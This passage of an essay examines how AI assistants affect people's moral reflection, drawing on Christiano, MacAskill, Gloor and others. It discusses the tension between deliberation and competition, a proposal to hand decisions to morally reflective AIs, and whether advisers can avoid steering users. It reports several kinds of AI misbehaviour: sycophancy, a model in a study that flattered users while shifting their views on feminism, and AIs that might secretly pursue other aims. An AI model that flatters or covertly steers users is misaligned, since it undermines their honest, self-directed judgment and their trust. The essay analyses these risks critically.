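Ruth gives 2% after both the flattering conversation and the reasoning one, so the amount doesn't show whether she reflected. She might be right to give 10%, but after the persuasive conversation she would have trouble defending that figure to someone who knew about the university fees.

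The assistant that reasoned with Ruth also influenced her, because it chose which cases to bring up. Its opinion might have swayed her too, since a recommendation without reasons seemed to sway people in the experiment about selling a laptop to an uncle, so it was better for her to work through her own reasons before hearing it. This kind of conversation takes more effort, and few people would want one every week.

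### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

Better conversations won't be enough if other people gain by influencing what Ruth concludes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes deliberation from competition. People deliberate when they think about what they want, learn from each other and try to resolve their disagreements. They compete when they make money, run political campaigns, advertise or fight wars. Competition pushes people towards ideas that spread easily or help them win, whether or not they would accept those ideas on reflection.

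Christiano prefers to separate competition from reflection. AI systems that reliably did what people wanted could earn money for them and keep them safe while they thought at their own pace about how to use what their AIs had gained. The alternative of stopping competition until everyone had finished thinking would mean halting much of the economy as well as war.

Sycophancy shows how easily this separation can fail. A company that makes its assistant agreeable in order to keep subscribers lets competition affect what those subscribers think about their own lives, even if nobody at the company cares what they conclude.

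Christiano admits that persuasion is hard to classify as either deliberation or competition. People need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but talking also lets them manipulate each other. They might deliberate in separate groups for a long time, or agree on rules against manipulation, but Christiano expects any solution to be messy. Competition is also a useful check on deliberation, because communities that reason badly tend to lose out to those that reason better.

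Dai also wrote in a comment that people think and argue largely to appear intelligent, loyal or successful, which wins them status and allies. If AIs did the competing, Dai wasn't sure what would motivate people to deliberate, or how well they would do it. MacAskill similarly told Wiblin that reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. Wiblin added that people who become rich or powerful stop getting the pushback that sharpens their ideas. If they are right, an assistant that gives Ruth approval without her having to convince anyone removes one of the ordinary reasons for thinking hard.

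Christiano guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through failures that are harder to avoid. Dai guessed well over 50%. Neither had much evidence. Christiano thought the main danger behind the avoidable failures was that people would be able to lock in a poor view, so he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. Such a restriction makes sense on either estimate because it would protect people's ability to revise their values.

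A more drastic proposal is to let AI do much of the reflecting. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their values in response to good arguments. Its author, a pseudonymous blogger, worries that AI will otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of the 21st century. Before handing over these decisions, people should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other aims, are good at philosophy, and don't want to lock in their own current values. The AIs should also sometimes hold moral views that people don't, which a sycophantic model would be unlikely to do.

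If there are no moral facts, the AIs would decide like a parliament, with votes divided according to the views people would reach after ideal reflection. For instance, if half of humanity would conclude that only total welfare matters, that view would get half the votes. But if many people's values are under-defined, no single division of the votes is correct.

The proposal protects moral reflection, but not necessarily people's own reflection. Ruth could still hear arguments and change her mind, but her conclusions on the largest questions would count for much less. A realist who thinks that AIs would get closer to the moral truth might accept this. An anti-realist would find it harder to accept, because part of what reflection does is make a view one's own. Lang similarly argues that no one else can do the work of becoming the person one wants to be, although an adviser can help.

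### Can anyone help people reflect without steering them?

Any procedure for reflection has values built into it. Gloor accepts that nobody can do philosophy without some method, so even an adviser that tries to be neutral already favors some ways of thinking over others. Lang doubts that Socrates himself was neutral, since something must have determined which questions he asked. Letting users choose every rule can't solve the problem. If Ruth could change the rule her adviser uses to decide whether her values have really changed, the adviser would have to use the old rule to approve the new one, and would then lose the authority it had relied on to approve it.

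Anyone who protects reflection has to hold something fixed, at least for a while. But this isn't a reason to protect present values instead, because that means fixing both the values and a method for interpreting them. MacAskill compares the aim of protecting reflection to that of the convention that wrote the US constitution, which chose a process that allowed for experiment and didn't try to settle every outcome. The process still isn't neutral, since one built on giving reasons will suit people who like to argue better than people who trust tradition.

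An assistant that challenges people can also steer them. Frantzi and colleagues found that a model could praise people's remarks about feminism while moving their opinions in one direction. An assistant could also do this by asking probing questions. Lang adds that people tend to give machines too much authority. If an adviser told Ruth that she was secretly generous, she might believe it and become more generous as a result.

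Lang replies that advertisers, politicians, friends and relatives already influence our values, and that many separate personal advisers would be less dangerous than a single central one. This is not very reassuring, because millions of those advisers may run on the same model and influence people in the same direction.

Openness about influence is a better safeguard, as in Forethought's example of the senator's aide. But warnings may not be enough, since the banner about sycophancy had no clear effect on how right users felt. Testing is more promising. Researchers could give an assistant the same question from thousands of simulated users like Helen and Omar, and check whether it challenges both sides equally carefully.

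The model shouldn't always raise the same number of objections to every view, because some views deserve more. Josiah doesn't need a balanced account of slavery. Someone therefore has to judge which objections are good, and the model's leanings can affect that judgment. Tests of this kind can detect a crude bias, but they can't rule out all steering.

### People who would rather not reflect

Users may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people liked the challenging chatbot less even though they felt they had learned more from it. MacAskill and Davidson accept that competition may push companies towards sycophancy, but argue that some improvements cost a company almost nothing, because users who find it mildly annoying to examine their values won't switch assistants over it. They also think people's expectations are still forming, so early assistants could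 teach the public to expect some honesty.

This is plausible as a claim about the market if the challenges are occasional and come when something important is at stake. But training can amplify slight preferences in people's ratings, so an annoyance far too small to make anyone switch assistants could still teach a model to stop challenging people. Companies would therefore have to keep such ratings from determining how often their assistants challenge people.

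Miriam, the religious believer who wants to be steadfast, doesn't want to reflect on her faith, and may see an assistant that keeps inviting her to do so as another hostile persuader. Gloor's view partly supports her, since people differ in how much reflection suits them, but Gloor advises nearly everyone against ruling it out completely. Protecting reflection only means keeping the option open. Her assistant can agree not to raise objections to her faith, as long as it doesn't flatter her for refusing to hear them and she can withdraw the request at any time.

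That answers Miriam if she is deciding only for herself and is content to be able to leave. It doesn't satisfy someone who wants to give up that ability for good, or a community that wants to make sure its children never question its teachings. A policy of protecting reflection takes sides against them. I would defend it in the children's case because they haven't agreed to anything.

The case is weaker for the adult, who would be giving up only their own freedom, but people who feel certain today can be wrong about what they will want in thirty years.

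The last objection comes from anti-realism. If reflection could lead Ruth to 2% or to 10%, and nothing makes either correct, protecting the process that leads her to one or the other may seem pointless. But reflection can rule out some views even if it doesn't single one out. Suppose none of Ruth's hundred runs ended with her giving nothing or holding a view that depended on a false claim about aid. She would then have good reason to avoid those views, whichever of the others she chose. Gloor sees nothing wrong with under-defined values if people know they have them and accept it.

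This reply succeeds, but it limits what an assistant can claim. The assistant can't tell Ruth that she would "really" want to give 10% if her reflection could just as well have ended at 2%. It can show her the reasons for each figure and which of her other commitments each would affect, and then she has to choose.
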